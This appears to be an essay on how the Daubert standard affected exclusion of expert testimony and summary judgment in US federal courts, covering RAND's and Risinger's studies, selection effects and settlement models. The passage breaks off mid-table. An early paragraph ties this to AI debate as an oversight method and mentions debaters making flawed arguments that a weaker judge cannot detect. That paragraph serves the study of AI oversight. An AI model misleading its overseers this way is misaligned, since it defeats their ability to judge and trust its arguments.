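# Measured effects of Daubert on exclusion rates and summary judgment outcomes

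## How courts screen expert evidence and how exclusion can end a case

In a United States federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert witness. For much of the twentieth century, the usual test was whether other scientists generally accepted the expert's method. In 1993, the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* and told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant, which lawyers call gatekeeping. A person who sues over a drug or a chemical usually cannot win without an expert, so excluding one witness can end the case before a jury hears anything. Researchers have tried to measure how often judges exclude experts and whether the screening has shifted outcomes in defendants' favor.

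The same record is of some interest to people who work on AI debate, a method for overseeing AI systems in which two of them argue opposing positions and a less capable judge decides between them. A debater may make a flawed argument in which neither the judge nor the opponent can find the error. One possible remedy is a rule that gives no credit to arguments that can't be checked. Federal judges have worked under a rule close to that for three decades, usually knowing less science than the expert witnesses.

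### The parties, the expert and the burden of proof

In a civil lawsuit, the plaintiff, who claims to have been wronged, carries the burden of proof against the defendant. In a typical suit over a harmful product, the plaintiff must show that the defendant did something the law forbids (such as selling a defective product or failing to warn of a danger), that the plaintiff suffered an injury, and that the product caused it. The plaintiff must prove each of these by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. If the evidence on any of them is evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

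Causation is often the hardest element to prove. In a suit over a toxic substance, the plaintiff must show both general causation (the substance can cause this kind of injury) and specific causation (it did cause this plaintiff's injury). Jurors cannot work out either from everyday experience.

Ordinary witnesses report what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions that draw on specialized knowledge. Each side normally finds and pays its own experts. The side that offers the testimony is called its proponent, and the other side's request that the judge exclude or limit it is called a challenge. Defendants' experts face challenges too, and in criminal trials the proponent is often the prosecution.

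One reason judges screen expert testimony is that experts are paid to give it. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the handbook on scientific evidence that federal judges use, describes a 1996 case about asbestos in cigarette filters. Standard tests on a dead smoker's lung tissue had found none of the relevant fibers. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist in building materials, who found them using his usual high-temperature test. He had never tried the test on tissue before the lawsuit, and he admitted that the heat could alter the sample. The appeals court upheld the exclusion of his testimony, and Judge Posner wrote that *Daubert* aims to stop scientists from testifying for a fee to things they did not reach by their normal professional methods. The argument against such screening is that cross-examination and opposing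 experts can already expose bad testimony at trial, and that a judge who screens too eagerly takes over the jury's job.

### From Frye to the present Rule 702

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Federal and state courts widely adopted this test. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which took effect in 1975, allowed a qualified expert to testify if specialized knowledge would help the jury. The rule did not mention *Frye*, and lawyers argued for years over whether the old test had survived.

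In *Daubert* the Supreme Court held that it had not, at least as the only test. The justices instead read a reliability requirement into the rule's words "scientific" and "knowledge": an expert's claim has to derive from the scientific method. They gave trial judges a list of considerations, usually counted as four:

- Testing: can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so? The Court tied this to falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to refutation.
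- Peer review: has the work gone through review and publication, where other scientists might catch its flaws?
- Error rate: how often does the technique give a wrong answer, and do standards exist to control its use?
- General acceptance: do scientists in the field accept it? This is the Frye test, now one consideration among several.

The National Academies count five factors because they list the standards separately from the error rate. No single factor is decisive, and a judge may use others, such as whether the expert accounted for obvious alternative explanations. The testing factor matters most for the comparison with AI debate. The committee that drafts the evidence rules explained this factor in a 2000 note, printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The judge asks whether someone can challenge the theory "in some objective sense", or whether it is a subjective approach that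 nobody can reasonably assess.

*Daubert* changed the judge's job more clearly than it changed how hard it is to admit expert testimony. Under *Frye*, a judge could largely rely on whether the relevant field accepted a method. Now the judge has to understand the science well enough to form a view, and Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in a partial dissent that the Court was asking judges to become "amateur scientists". The new test is looser in that it can admit a sound method that only a minority of scientists use, but stricter in that acceptance within a field does not save testimony if the field itself is unreliable (the Court's later examples were astrology and necromancy). The Court stressed the judge's duty to screen evidence, but added that cross-examination and contrary evidence were the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence", which some judges took as permission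 to leave doubts about reliability to the jury. It would have been hard to predict from the opinion alone whether exclusions would rise.

Two later decisions added to *Daubert*. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when too wide an "analytical gap" separates it from the data, and told appeals courts to overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. The experts in that case had linked a man's lung cancer to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, relying in part on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned a tire-failure analyst, the Court extended the reliability requirement to all experts, including those who rely on technical training or experience. It let trial judges choose which *Daubert* factors suit the expert's field.

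An amendment in 2000 wrote these decisions into Rule 702, adding three reliability conditions to the existing ones. Another, in force since December 1, 2023, put the burden of proof into the text: an expert may testify only if the proponent "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not" that

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one) to understand the evidence or decide a fact;
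- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The drafters did not regard the 2023 burden as new. In their note, reproduced in the U.S. Code, they wrote that many courts had applied the rules incorrectly by treating the second and fourth conditions as matters for the jury to weigh. They also wanted to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support, especially in forensic work. Determining whether judges now exclude more expert evidence than before requires counting rulings.

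The proponent has to show only that the expert's testimony is reliable, not that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can both pass, and the jury then chooses between them. But every step of the reasoning has to be reliable. The committee quotes an appeals court's view that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, which makes the test harder to meet for a long argument.

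### The route from report to appeal

Before trial, each side in a lawsuit discloses the experts it plans to call. A hired expert normally must submit a written report stating every opinion, the reasons and data behind it, and the expert's qualifications and fee. The other side's lawyers can then question the expert under oath in a pretrial deposition. They should be able to identify the weak points in the expert's testimony from the report and deposition.

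If lawyers think the weak points in an opposing expert's testimony are serious enough, they file a challenge, often called a *Daubert* motion. Judges may rule on it before or during trial. They have no duty to examine an expert nobody objects to, so the number of exclusions depends on lawyers' choices as well as judges' strictness.

Some judges then hear the experts in person at length, and others decide from the written submissions. According to the National Academies, the basic requirement is that both parties get an opportunity to be heard. In one case, an appeals court found no error in excluding expert evidence without a hearing, because the plaintiff had already submitted affidavits, a detailed account of the proposed testimony and a legal memorandum. But refusing a hearing may be an error when the ruling depends on disputed facts.

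The judge must then admit, exclude or limit the testimony and give reasons on the record. The judge cannot decline to decide. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a trial judge held a full hearing, said he did not know enough to justify excluding the witnesses, and let the jury hear them. The appeals court held that he had abdicated his gatekeeping role. The side offering the testimony has to show that it is reliable, so a judge who remains unpersuaded must exclude it.

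Excluding an expert can end a lawsuit by leading to summary judgment, a ruling that disposes of a claim without trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the admissible evidence. Defendants often file the two motions together. They ask the judge to exclude the plaintiff's causation expert and argue that without the expert the plaintiff has no evidence of causation, which the plaintiff must prove. If the judge excludes the expert, summary judgment usually follows. The third edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) states that plaintiffs who lose their expert proof on a crucial issue cannot win and usually cannot reach a jury. A defendant who loses an expert can still rely on the plaintiff's burden of proof. The plaintiff's case survives if the judge excludes only part of the testimony and enough remains, or if other admissible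 evidence covers the same point.

In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), for example, a man with mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, blamed fibers that his father had carried home on his clothes from his railroad job. Two experts agreed with him, but both assumed that his exposure had been substantial. Neither had any information about how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work or how much had reached the son. The appeals court ruled that their opinions lacked a sufficient factual basis and upheld summary judgment for the railroad.

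On appeal, the losing side can argue that the trial judge used the wrong legal framework, and the appeals court decides that question afresh. If the framework was right, the appeals court defers to the ruling unless it was an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges can therefore reach opposite results on similar testimony, and both rulings can stand. But the appeals court did reverse an exclusion in *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), a case about a cabin fire. Both sides accepted the investigator's qualifications and method, but the trial judge had excluded his opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses. The appeals court held that weighing the evidence in that way was the jury's task.

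### The Bendectin case

*Daubert* itself went through nearly all of these stages, some of them twice. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with limb defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a morning sickness drug made by Merrell Dow, and their families sued the company. About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States used the drug between 1957 and 1982.

Merrell Dow moved for summary judgment, arguing that the plaintiffs could not prove causation. The plaintiffs responded with eight experts, who offered three kinds of evidence: reanalyses of other scientists' studies of human births, which found a statistical link that the original researchers had not reported; birth defects in laboratory animals; and similarities between Bendectin's chemical structure and that of drugs suspected of causing birth defects. The trial judge applied the *Frye* test, found that scientists did not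 generally accept these methods as proof of causation, and granted the motion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed. The Supreme Court then rejected *Frye* as the governing test and sent the case back without deciding whether the experts met the new one.

When the case returned, the appeals court took up the question itself. Judge Kozinski (1995), in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc. (on Remand)*, wrote for a visibly uneasy panel, describing judges as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". He therefore looked for signs of reliability that an outsider can check. The first was whether the experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, and none had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before being hired for this or related litigation. The second was whether they had published it, and none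 had, although the litigation had run for over a decade. A party whose experts have neither can still have them explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to some objective source that supports the method. The court held that the plaintiffs had not done enough, because they offered only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability".

The court excluded the testimony of Dr. Palmer as unreliable. He was the only expert willing to say that Bendectin had caused these children's injuries, but he had no tested or testable theory of how he had ruled out other causes. The court was more lenient with the other experts because they had written their affidavits while *Frye* was still the law. Kozinski said that if reliability had been the only issue, he would have been inclined to give the plaintiffs another chance to show that this testimony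 was reliable.

Their testimony failed instead on relevance, which the Supreme Court had called "fit". California law required the plaintiffs to show that the drug more likely than not caused their injuries, and limb defects also occur without it. The court took this to mean that Bendectin had to more than double the risk. Suppose a defect occurs in 1 of every 1,000 births. Among 100,000 women who take a drug, about 100 such births would have happened anyway. If the actual number is 150, the drug accounts for 50 of them, and the chance that it caused any given child's defect is one in three. The chance exceeds one half only when the number exceeds 200. In general, let *R* be the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. The share of cases due to the drug is (*R* − 1)/*R*, which exceeds one half only if *R* is greater than 2. The plaintiffs' statistical experts did not claim a doubling,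 and those who relied on animal studies and chemistry put no figure on the risk. The court held the testimony inadmissible and upheld summary judgment for Merrell Dow a second time.

The company won under both the old and new tests, so Daubert itself is not evidence that the new standard changes results. The court excluded most of the experts on grounds other than reliability, which was the new requirement.

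## What theory predicts about exclusion rates and the balance between the parties

If *Daubert* made the test for expert evidence stricter, the exclusion rate can rise, stay flat or fall, because lawyers respond to the rulings. They drop experts who are likely to fail, settle cases they would once have tried, and file motions they would once have thought hopeless. Without these responses, judges would exclude more experts and more plaintiffs would lose at summary judgment, and almost any count of rulings would show the change.

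### The denominator of an exclusion rate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parties to federal lawsuits offer 1,000 experts in one year. Opponents challenge 100 of them, and judges exclude 50. Some years later the parties again offer 1,000 experts, but opponents challenge 300 and judges exclude 150. The exclusion rate (exclusions divided by challenges) is 50% in both years, but the share of all experts whom judges exclude triples from 5% to 15%.

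The 50% figure is useful to a lawyer deciding whether to file a motion, while the 5% and 15% figures show how much expert evidence the screening removes. The effect on litigation as a whole should be measured as a share of cases. If the 150 excluded experts come from 100 lawsuits out of 5,000 filed, then 2% of lawsuits lose an expert, and even fewer end because of it.

Judges may have become stricter even though the exclusion rate stayed at 50%. Lawyers presumably challenge the most vulnerable experts first, so the 300 should be stronger on average than the original 100. Judges who still exclude half of a stronger group are applying a tougher test. This assumes that lawyers chose their targets well in the earlier year, which we can't tell from the exclusion rate alone.

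Researchers mostly calculate exclusion rates as a share of challenges, because challenges leave a record and unchallenged experts are hard to count. For trials, *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) cites a study that found experts in 86% of California civil jury trials in 1985–86, and two others that found them in 57 of 90 civil trials in Dallas and 131 of 183 cases in three cities. These figures leave out experts in the many lawsuits that end before trial, where most of the screening happens.

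The measured exclusion rate also depends on the unit of counting. One motion may attack three experts, and one expert may offer five opinions of which the judge strikes only one. A study that counts any limit on testimony as an exclusion will report a higher rate for the same rulings than a study that counts only experts whom the judge bars entirely.

### The selection effect

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases a researcher can observe are not a random sample of all cases. Another invented example shows how it could affect exclusion rates. Of 1,000 experts, 100 are weak, 200 are borderline and 700 are solid. Under a new, strict standard, judges exclude every weak expert, half of the borderline ones and none of the solid ones, and they never change this practice.

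Suppose a new standard takes effect after the parties have hired their experts. Opponents challenge 300 weak and borderline experts, and judges exclude 200, or 67%. Lawyers then learn the standard and stop hiring weak experts, so opponents challenge only the 200 borderline ones, and judges exclude 100, or 50%. Finally, motions become routine, and opponents also challenge 100 solid experts but lose every time. Judges now exclude 100 of 300, or 33%. The rate has halved even though judges are just as strict as before and the standard still keeps weak experts out of court. RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001) reports that exclusions rose and later fell, a pattern that could therefore reflect either judges becoming less strict or lawyers adapting.

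Economists have worked on a similar problem with trials since Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes that reach court are "neither a random nor a representative sample" of all disputes. Klerman and Lee explain the model behind this claim in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). In the model, each dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short, with a boundary where legal liability begins. Both sides know where the boundary is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies.

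Suppose the defendant's estimate is more favorable to the defense than the plaintiff's by one standard deviation (roughly the typical size of an estimating error). If the plaintiff places the case on the boundary, she gives herself a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant gives her 16%. That gap of 34 percentage points can easily prevent a settlement. If she places the case two standard deviations on the losing side, she puts her chance at about 2% and the defendant puts it at 0.1%. They differ by only about 2 percentage points, so they will probably settle. Close cases are therefore more likely than others to go to trial, and if the law moves the boundary, different cases become close.

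The same reasoning applies to challenges. Few opponents will pay to challenge an expert who is sure to be admitted, and few proponents will hire one who is sure to be excluded. Judges therefore see mostly borderline experts, whether the standard is strict or lenient. Once lawyers learn which experts a new standard excludes, the exclusion rate may drift back to roughly its old level.

The strength of this effect in practice is less clear. Priest and Klein also predicted that when both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs would tend to win half of all trials whatever the legal standard, and they thought win rates were therefore no guide to the standard. Klerman and Lee accept the basic point about non-random samples but reject most of the rest. The 50% result holds only as the parties' predictions become almost perfect. Priest and Klein thought real litigation was close to that limit because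 about 1% of cases reached trial and they inferred that the rest settled. But many of those cases end on motions such as summary judgment, and a better estimate of the US settlement rate is about two-thirds. Selection is then only partial, and a change in win rates can still be some evidence of a change in the law.

The direction of the distortion also varies. *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (Shavell 1996) shows that plaintiffs could win any share of trials, whatever share they would have won among the settled cases. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell 2003) gives an example in which 99% of defendants are liable for $100,000 and 1% can prove that they are not, but plaintiffs can't tell the two groups apart. Plaintiffs demand about $100,000 from everyone. The liable defendants pay and the others go to trial, so defendants win every trial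 even though 99% of all defendants are liable.

In real disputes, too, the cases that go to trial can be weaker or stronger than those that don't, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. Klerman and Lee describe a study of malpractice claims in which 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so trials overrepresented the weaker claims. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, judges for a time took jury verdicts even in settled cases, and juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the litigated cases and 37% in the settled ones.

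A new standard may also change which lawsuits reach federal judges. Some defendants sued in state court can transfer the case to federal court (removal). Jurs and DeVito reason that defendants who expect *Daubert* to be stricter than their state's Frye test will remove more cases. Federal courts would then hear more of the disputes in which defendants hope to exclude an expert.

### How an even-handed rule can favor defendants

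Rule 702 applies the same standard to both sides' experts, but only the plaintiff also has to prove the claim. If neither side has admissible evidence on causation, the defendant therefore wins by default.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side has one key expert and the judge excludes each independently with probability 0.4. The plaintiff wins 50% of the time if both experts testify, 60% if only hers does, and never if hers is excluded.

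| Who testifies | Probability | Plaintiff's chance of winning | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both experts | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Only the plaintiff's | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| Only the defendant's | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.324, so an even-handed rule has cut the plaintiff's chance of winning from 50% to 32.4%. Even if she were certain to win, rather than 60% likely to, whenever the judge excluded only the defendant's expert, her overall chance would be just 0.6 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 42%.

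In general, let *p* be the plaintiff's chance of winning when both experts testify, *w* her chance when only hers does, and *q* the probability that the judge excludes any given expert. With screening, her chance is (1 − *q*)[(1 − *q*)*p* + *qw*]. This is higher than *p* only if *w* is greater than *p*(2 − *q*)/(1 − *q*), which is always more than twice *p*. A plaintiff who starts with even odds therefore can't gain, but one who starts at 20%, and whose chance rises to 50% without the defendant's expert, gains slightly from light screening (at *q* = 0.1 her chance becomes 20.7%). So the rule doesn't necessarily hurt every plaintiff, but it will usually hurt those with a reasonable case.

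If the plaintiff hired a second expert and the judge's two rulings were independent, at least one expert would survive with probability 0.84, and her chance would recover to about 45%. But experts who rely on the same studies tend to be excluded together, and a second one costs money. She also can't wait to see whether the first is excluded before hiring another. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), as the National Academies recount in the third edition of their manual, the trial judge let the plaintiffs' experts testify and the jury found for the plaintiffs. The appeals court then held that the judge should have excluded the experts, and gave judgment to the defendants. The Supreme Court refused the plaintiffs a new trial to offer better evidence.

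The size of the asymmetry depends on what the expert is meant to prove. *Do Daubert Motions Really Work?* (2016), an article from the law firm Stites & Harbison, points out that financial experts usually don't supply an element on which the whole claim depends, because a plaintiff can often prove damages in other ways. Excluding an accountant should therefore end fewer cases than excluding a toxicologist. The article also uses the burden of proof to explain why defendants file most challenges (71% in one large federal sample), and suggests that some parties challenge an opposing expert mainly because they expect a challenge to their own. In criminal cases the prosecution has the burden, so the asymmetry would favor the accused.

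The fall to 32.4% may not be an injustice. If the excluded experts were wrong about causation, the plaintiff's original 50% was too high. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect a shift towards defendants, but it doesn't show whether the shift makes outcomes more accurate.

### How a ruling can bring on a settlement

Most of the plaintiffs in that example would not go to trial. Shavell's model of settlement starts from the worst deal each side would accept. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost her $20,000. She will accept no less than $70,000 − $20,000 = $50,000. If the defendant thinks her chance is 50% and a trial would cost him $25,000, he will pay up to $50,000 + $25,000 = $75,000. Both would prefer any settlement between $50,000 and $75,000 to a trial. If he thinks her chance is only 20%, he will pay at most $45,000, which is less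 than she would accept, so no deal is possible.

The parties can settle if the plaintiff's estimate of the expected judgment exceeds the defendant's by no more than their combined trial costs, here $45,000. A plaintiff's confidence doesn't by itself lead to trial, because a defendant who shares it will pay more to settle. Trials happen when she expects a much larger judgment than he does.

Disagreement about whether the judge will admit an expert could produce that entire gap. Suppose both sides agree that the plaintiff has an 80% chance of winning if her expert testifies and will certainly lose otherwise. She puts the chance of admission at 7 in 8, which gives her the 70%. The defendant puts it at 1 in 4, which gives him the 20%. They can't settle, so they wait for the ruling, which removes the disagreement. If the judge admits the expert, both now put her chance of winning at 80%, and any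 settlement between $60,000 and $105,000 is better for both than a trial. If the judge excludes the expert, both put her chance at zero, so she has nothing to bargain with, and summary judgment will probably follow.

Cooper (2015), in *Timing and Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts*, applied Shavell's theory to Daubert rulings, which he called possible "inflection points for settlement", and derived the testable prediction that slow rulings prolong lawsuits. Under the theory, a ruling doesn't always lead to settlement, because a judge may limit the testimony in a way that leaves the parties disagreeing about what remains, and people tend to be optimistic about their own chances. Disagreement matters more when more money is at stake. Shavell notes that a difference of 10 percentage points in the parties' estimates of the plaintiff's chances is worth $1,000 when the claim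 is for $10,000, but $100,000 when the claim is for $1 million.

Parties may also settle before any ruling, which makes the effect of a stricter standard harder to measure. Suppose a stricter standard leads both sides to think the plaintiff's expert has a 50% chance of being admitted. The expected judgment is then $40,000, and they can settle for anything from $20,000 to $65,000. When both sides were sure the expert would be admitted, the range was $60,000 to $105,000. If they settle at the midpoint each time, the plaintiff receives $40,000 less under the stricter standard, although no judge has excluded anyone or granted summary judgment. Settlement amounts are often confidential, so this part of the effect could be large and still not appear in court records.

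### Telling a real shift from a change in the cases

An exclusion rate or a plaintiff win rate at trial can move because outcomes have shifted towards defendants, or because a different set of cases has reached the judge. The following observations would help to separate the two:

- Judges who receive identical testimony exclude it more often under one standard than under the other. Lawyers can't select the cases in such an experiment, although it measures rulings and not the results of lawsuits.
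- Exclusions rise as a share of all cases filed, and parties also withdraw more experts before a ruling. A fall in exclusions per challenge would then be weak evidence that judges had relaxed.
- Summary judgments for defendants rise as a share of all cases filed, mainly in claims that depend on an expert. If claims that need no expert show the same rise, the cause probably lies elsewhere.
- Plaintiffs recover less per case filed, counting settlements and dismissals along with verdicts. If the only change is in which cases the parties settle, trial results may move while this average stays roughly the same.
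- The number and type of lawsuits filed stay steady while outcomes change. If lawyers start turning away people with weaker evidence, the average recovery per case may hold up even though fewer injured people recover anything.
- Outcomes move towards defendants in states that adopt *Daubert*, but not over the same years in similar states that keep the Frye test.
- Defendants in Frye states remove more cases after the federal courts adopt *Daubert*, and fewer once their own state adopts it. This would be good evidence of which standard defendants think is stricter, but only indirect evidence that they win more often under it.

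## Studies of written court opinions, including RAND's

The first researchers to measure the effects of *Daubert* worked mostly from written opinions, in which judges explain their rulings. Researchers can search legal databases such as Westlaw for rulings on expert evidence and compare those from before 1993 with those from after. The main study of this kind in civil cases found that judges had become stricter, but researchers found almost no change in criminal cases. Judges don't write an opinion for every ruling, and the rulings they do write up may differ from the rest.

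### RAND's sample of civil cases

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill did the main civil study for RAND, a nonprofit research organization, which published it in 2001; a journal version followed in 2002. They used Westlaw to find opinions from federal district (trial) courts in civil cases between 1980 and 1999, and sampled about 400 in which one side had challenged expert evidence. They examined the type of evidence, whether the judge assessed its reliability, what part general acceptance played in that assessment, and whether the judge excluded the evidence.

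The mix of cases changed over those twenty years, and a simple comparison of early and late opinions could make that change look like a change in judges' standards. In an invented example, judges always exclude 70% of challenged toxicologists and 30% of challenged accountants. If toxicologists go from a quarter of all challenges to three quarters, the exclusion rate rises from 40% to 60% without any judge becoming stricter. Dixon and Gill therefore adjusted their estimates for case mix, in effect comparing toxicologists with toxicologists and accountants with accountants. The adjustment can only use characteristics that appear in the opinions, so it doesn't remove the selection effect. If lawyers hire better toxicologists after a strict ruling, those witnesses are still grouped with the earlier toxicologists.

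### More challenges and more exclusions

Raloff reports in *Science News* that Dixon counted about 20 challenges a year in the early 1980s and nearly 150 a year by the late 1990s, while the number of cases rose by 30%. Challenges per case therefore grew nearly sixfold.

Judges also granted a larger share of challenges, excluding roughly half of the challenged evidence before *Daubert* and as much as 70% in the years after it. The increase in challenges probably added more exclusions than the increase in the rate did. At an exclusion rate of 50%, 20 challenges a year lead to 10 exclusions and 150 lead to 75. At 70%, 150 challenges lead to 105.

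Judges' reasoning in the opinions also changed after *Daubert*. They were more likely to assess reliability at all, at first mainly in the hard sciences and later in other fields. In early opinions they often went through all the *Daubert* factors, but later they focused on the expert's theory, methods and procedures. General acceptance kept much of its importance. Dixon told a news agency that judges still often relied on it (Badertscher 2002, *Judges exclude expert testimony*).

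The same article includes a rougher count by Steven Milloy, a writer who supported stricter screening. He said that federal appeals courts had let only 10 of 31 experts testify since 1994, which implies an exclusion rate of 68%. That is close to the highest rate in the RAND study, but Milloy wasn't neutral, and the article doesn't explain how he chose his cases. His figure for trial courts (23 experts admitted in 73 lawsuits) isn't an exclusion rate, because it divides experts by lawsuits.

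Challenges and the exclusion rate rose together, which is fairly good evidence that judges became stricter. If the standard had stayed the same and lawyers had merely filed more challenges, the additional challenges should have targeted stronger experts, and the exclusion rate would have fallen. Lawyers in the 1980s may have left many weak experts unchallenged because they expected to lose. But if those experts became worth challenging after 1993, that also suggests a change in the standard, or at least in what lawyers thought it was.

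Cecil (2005) likewise concluded in *Ten years of judicial gatekeeping under Daubert* that surveys of federal judges and lawyers and studies of published cases both show more demanding standards.

### Why the exclusion rate fell again

Later in the period, judges found a smaller proportion of the challenged evidence unreliable and excluded a smaller proportion of it. Badertscher reports that Dixon and Gill took this as a sign that plaintiffs and defendants had adapted to the stricter standard by offering more credible experts.

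This is plausible, but the decline could also have happened because judges had become less strict or because lawyers were filing more challenges that had no chance of succeeding. Margaret Berger, a law professor who studied the effects of *Daubert*, told Raloff that defendants have an interest in challenging virtually every expert the plaintiff proposes and were doing so.

Dixon and Gill's data can't easily separate these explanations, because their sample contains only challenged experts. If plaintiffs had begun to hire better experts, the improvement should also appear among unchallenged experts, but judges have no reason to describe those experts in a written opinion on a challenge. Adaptation probably explains some of the decline, but how much is unclear.

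### Summary judgment

According to Adrogué and Ratliff's (2003) survey of *Daubert*'s first decade, RAND also found that closer scrutiny led to "more frequent exclusion of key expert testimony or summary judgment". This link between scrutiny and case outcomes matters most for the balance between the parties, but the summary does not separate exclusion from summary judgment or quantify either.

Commentators often quantify the finding by saying that the share of challenges that ended in summary judgment rose from 21% to 48%, and that over 90% of those judgments went against plaintiffs. These figures are unconfirmed, and even if they are correct, people tend to draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

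A rise to 48% of challenges with a written opinion would not mean that 48% of lawsuits with experts ended in summary judgment, since most experts face no challenge. Judges also have a strong reason to write an opinion when they grant summary judgment, because the ruling ends the case and the loser may appeal, whereas they can refuse to exclude an expert in one line. Written opinions will therefore tend to overrepresent the challenges that ended lawsuits.

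Another reason is that summary judgment was becoming more common anyway. Cecil, Eyre and colleagues found that the share of federal civil cases with at least one summary judgment motion rose from about 12% in 1975 to 17% in 1986. A comparison that starts in 1980 may therefore include some growth unrelated to experts.

The figure of over 90% would confirm that screening at this stage ends claims far more often than it ends defenses, but it wouldn't show that judges favored defendants. Defendants file most challenges and plaintiffs bear the burden of proof, so the figure would be lopsided even if judges treated both sides' experts identically.

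### What RAND declined to conclude

Dixon told Badertscher it wasn't certain whether *Daubert* had directly caused the stricter standards or merely coincided with them. The study also noted that the decision could have loosened the standard in some cases, because judges no longer had to exclude evidence that lacked general acceptance.

The move towards stricter screening had begun before 1993. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (Risinger 2000) describes the eight years before *Daubert* as a run-up, starting with a 1985 decision that rejected expert evidence on the herbicide Agent Orange. In 1991 Peter Huber published *Galileo's Revenge*, which popularized the phrase "junk science" and attacked the use of such evidence against civil defendants. Judges who read the book or shared its view might have become stricter without any instruction from the Supreme Court. *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* then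 added to the pressure before the period ended, so comparing years cannot separate the effects of the three decisions from each other or from the change in legal opinion.

Dixon and Gill also wrote in the abstract of their RAND study that whether judges were screening "in ways that produce better outcomes has not been determined". To find out, they would have needed to know which excluded experts were right, but an opinion records only what the judge thought. They left open whether judges knew enough science for the task, how *Daubert* had affected trial outcomes, and how much time and money the screening took. Dixon did tell Badertscher that he personally thought the ruling was a step in the right direction.

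Carl Cranor, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, studied judges' accuracy by comparing them with scientific bodies. Raloff reports that Cranor examined all 64 federal injury lawsuits since *Daubert* that involved toxic agents and mentioned case studies, which are descriptions of individual patients, such as a doctor's report that a patient developed liver failure soon after starting a drug. Judges rejected testimony based on case studies in 36 of the 64 lawsuits, or 56%. Yet the World Health Organization and the US Institute of Medicine accept case studies as evidence when they infer causes, especially for reactions to drugs and poisons.

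Cranor found a similar gap for animal studies. Courts tend to rank epidemiology (the statistical study of disease in human populations) above other scientific evidence, and some judges treat all animal studies as irrelevant. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, however, has classified at least a few chemicals as known human carcinogens without a confirming epidemiological result. It based nearly half of its "probable" carcinogen classifications on animal studies, often supported by laboratory work.

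The comparison is suggestive, but a scientific agency considers only general causation. A plaintiff must also prove specific causation, and evidence that is good enough for the agency may be little help in proving that. Cranor's count shows that judges often exclude a kind of evidence that scientists use, so it is unsafe to assume that every additional exclusion removed bad science. There is no equivalent count from before 1993, however, so Cranor's can't show that judges had become more hostile to case studies.

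David Michaels, a public health researcher, made a related complaint to Raloff. He said that *Daubert* encourages judges to examine studies one at a time, whereas scientists consider all the relevant studies together. An animal experiment, a chemical resemblance and a handful of case studies might each be too weak to support a conclusion about a drug, but persuasive together. A judge who excludes each of them separately never considers their combined weight. But scientists have no fixed rules for how much weight each kind of study deserves, so an expert who says that she has weighed everything together may be giving the judge very little to check.

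### Risinger's count of winners and losers

RAND had compared exclusions before and after *Daubert*. Risinger, a law professor at Seton Hall University, wanted to know which parties win disputes over exclusion. He searched Westlaw for opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and the beginning of August 1999 and found nearly 1,600, including 416 from federal appeals courts and 649 from federal district courts. He read the criminal cases himself, and a research assistant classified half of the federal civil ones. The assistant took the earliest, middle and latest sixths by date, which Risinger calls a random sample. It was not random, but this is probably harmless, since the three groups span the whole period.

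In nearly 90% of the civil appeals, a defendant had challenged a plaintiff's expert. The table gives the share of challenges that succeeded in the federal courts. A challenge counts as successful on appeal if the appeals court sided with the party that wanted the expert excluded, often by upholding an exclusion.

| Federal opinions citing *Daubert*, 1993–1999 | Challenges to the plaintiff's or prosecution's experts | Challenges to the defense's experts |
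|---|---|---|
| Civil, appeals courts | Nearly two-thirds | Slightly over half |
| Civil, district courts | Nearly two-thirds | Under half |
| Criminal, appeals courts | 6 of 67 | 44 of 54 |
| Criminal, district courts | 1 of 12 (expert restricted, not barred) | 28 of 42 |

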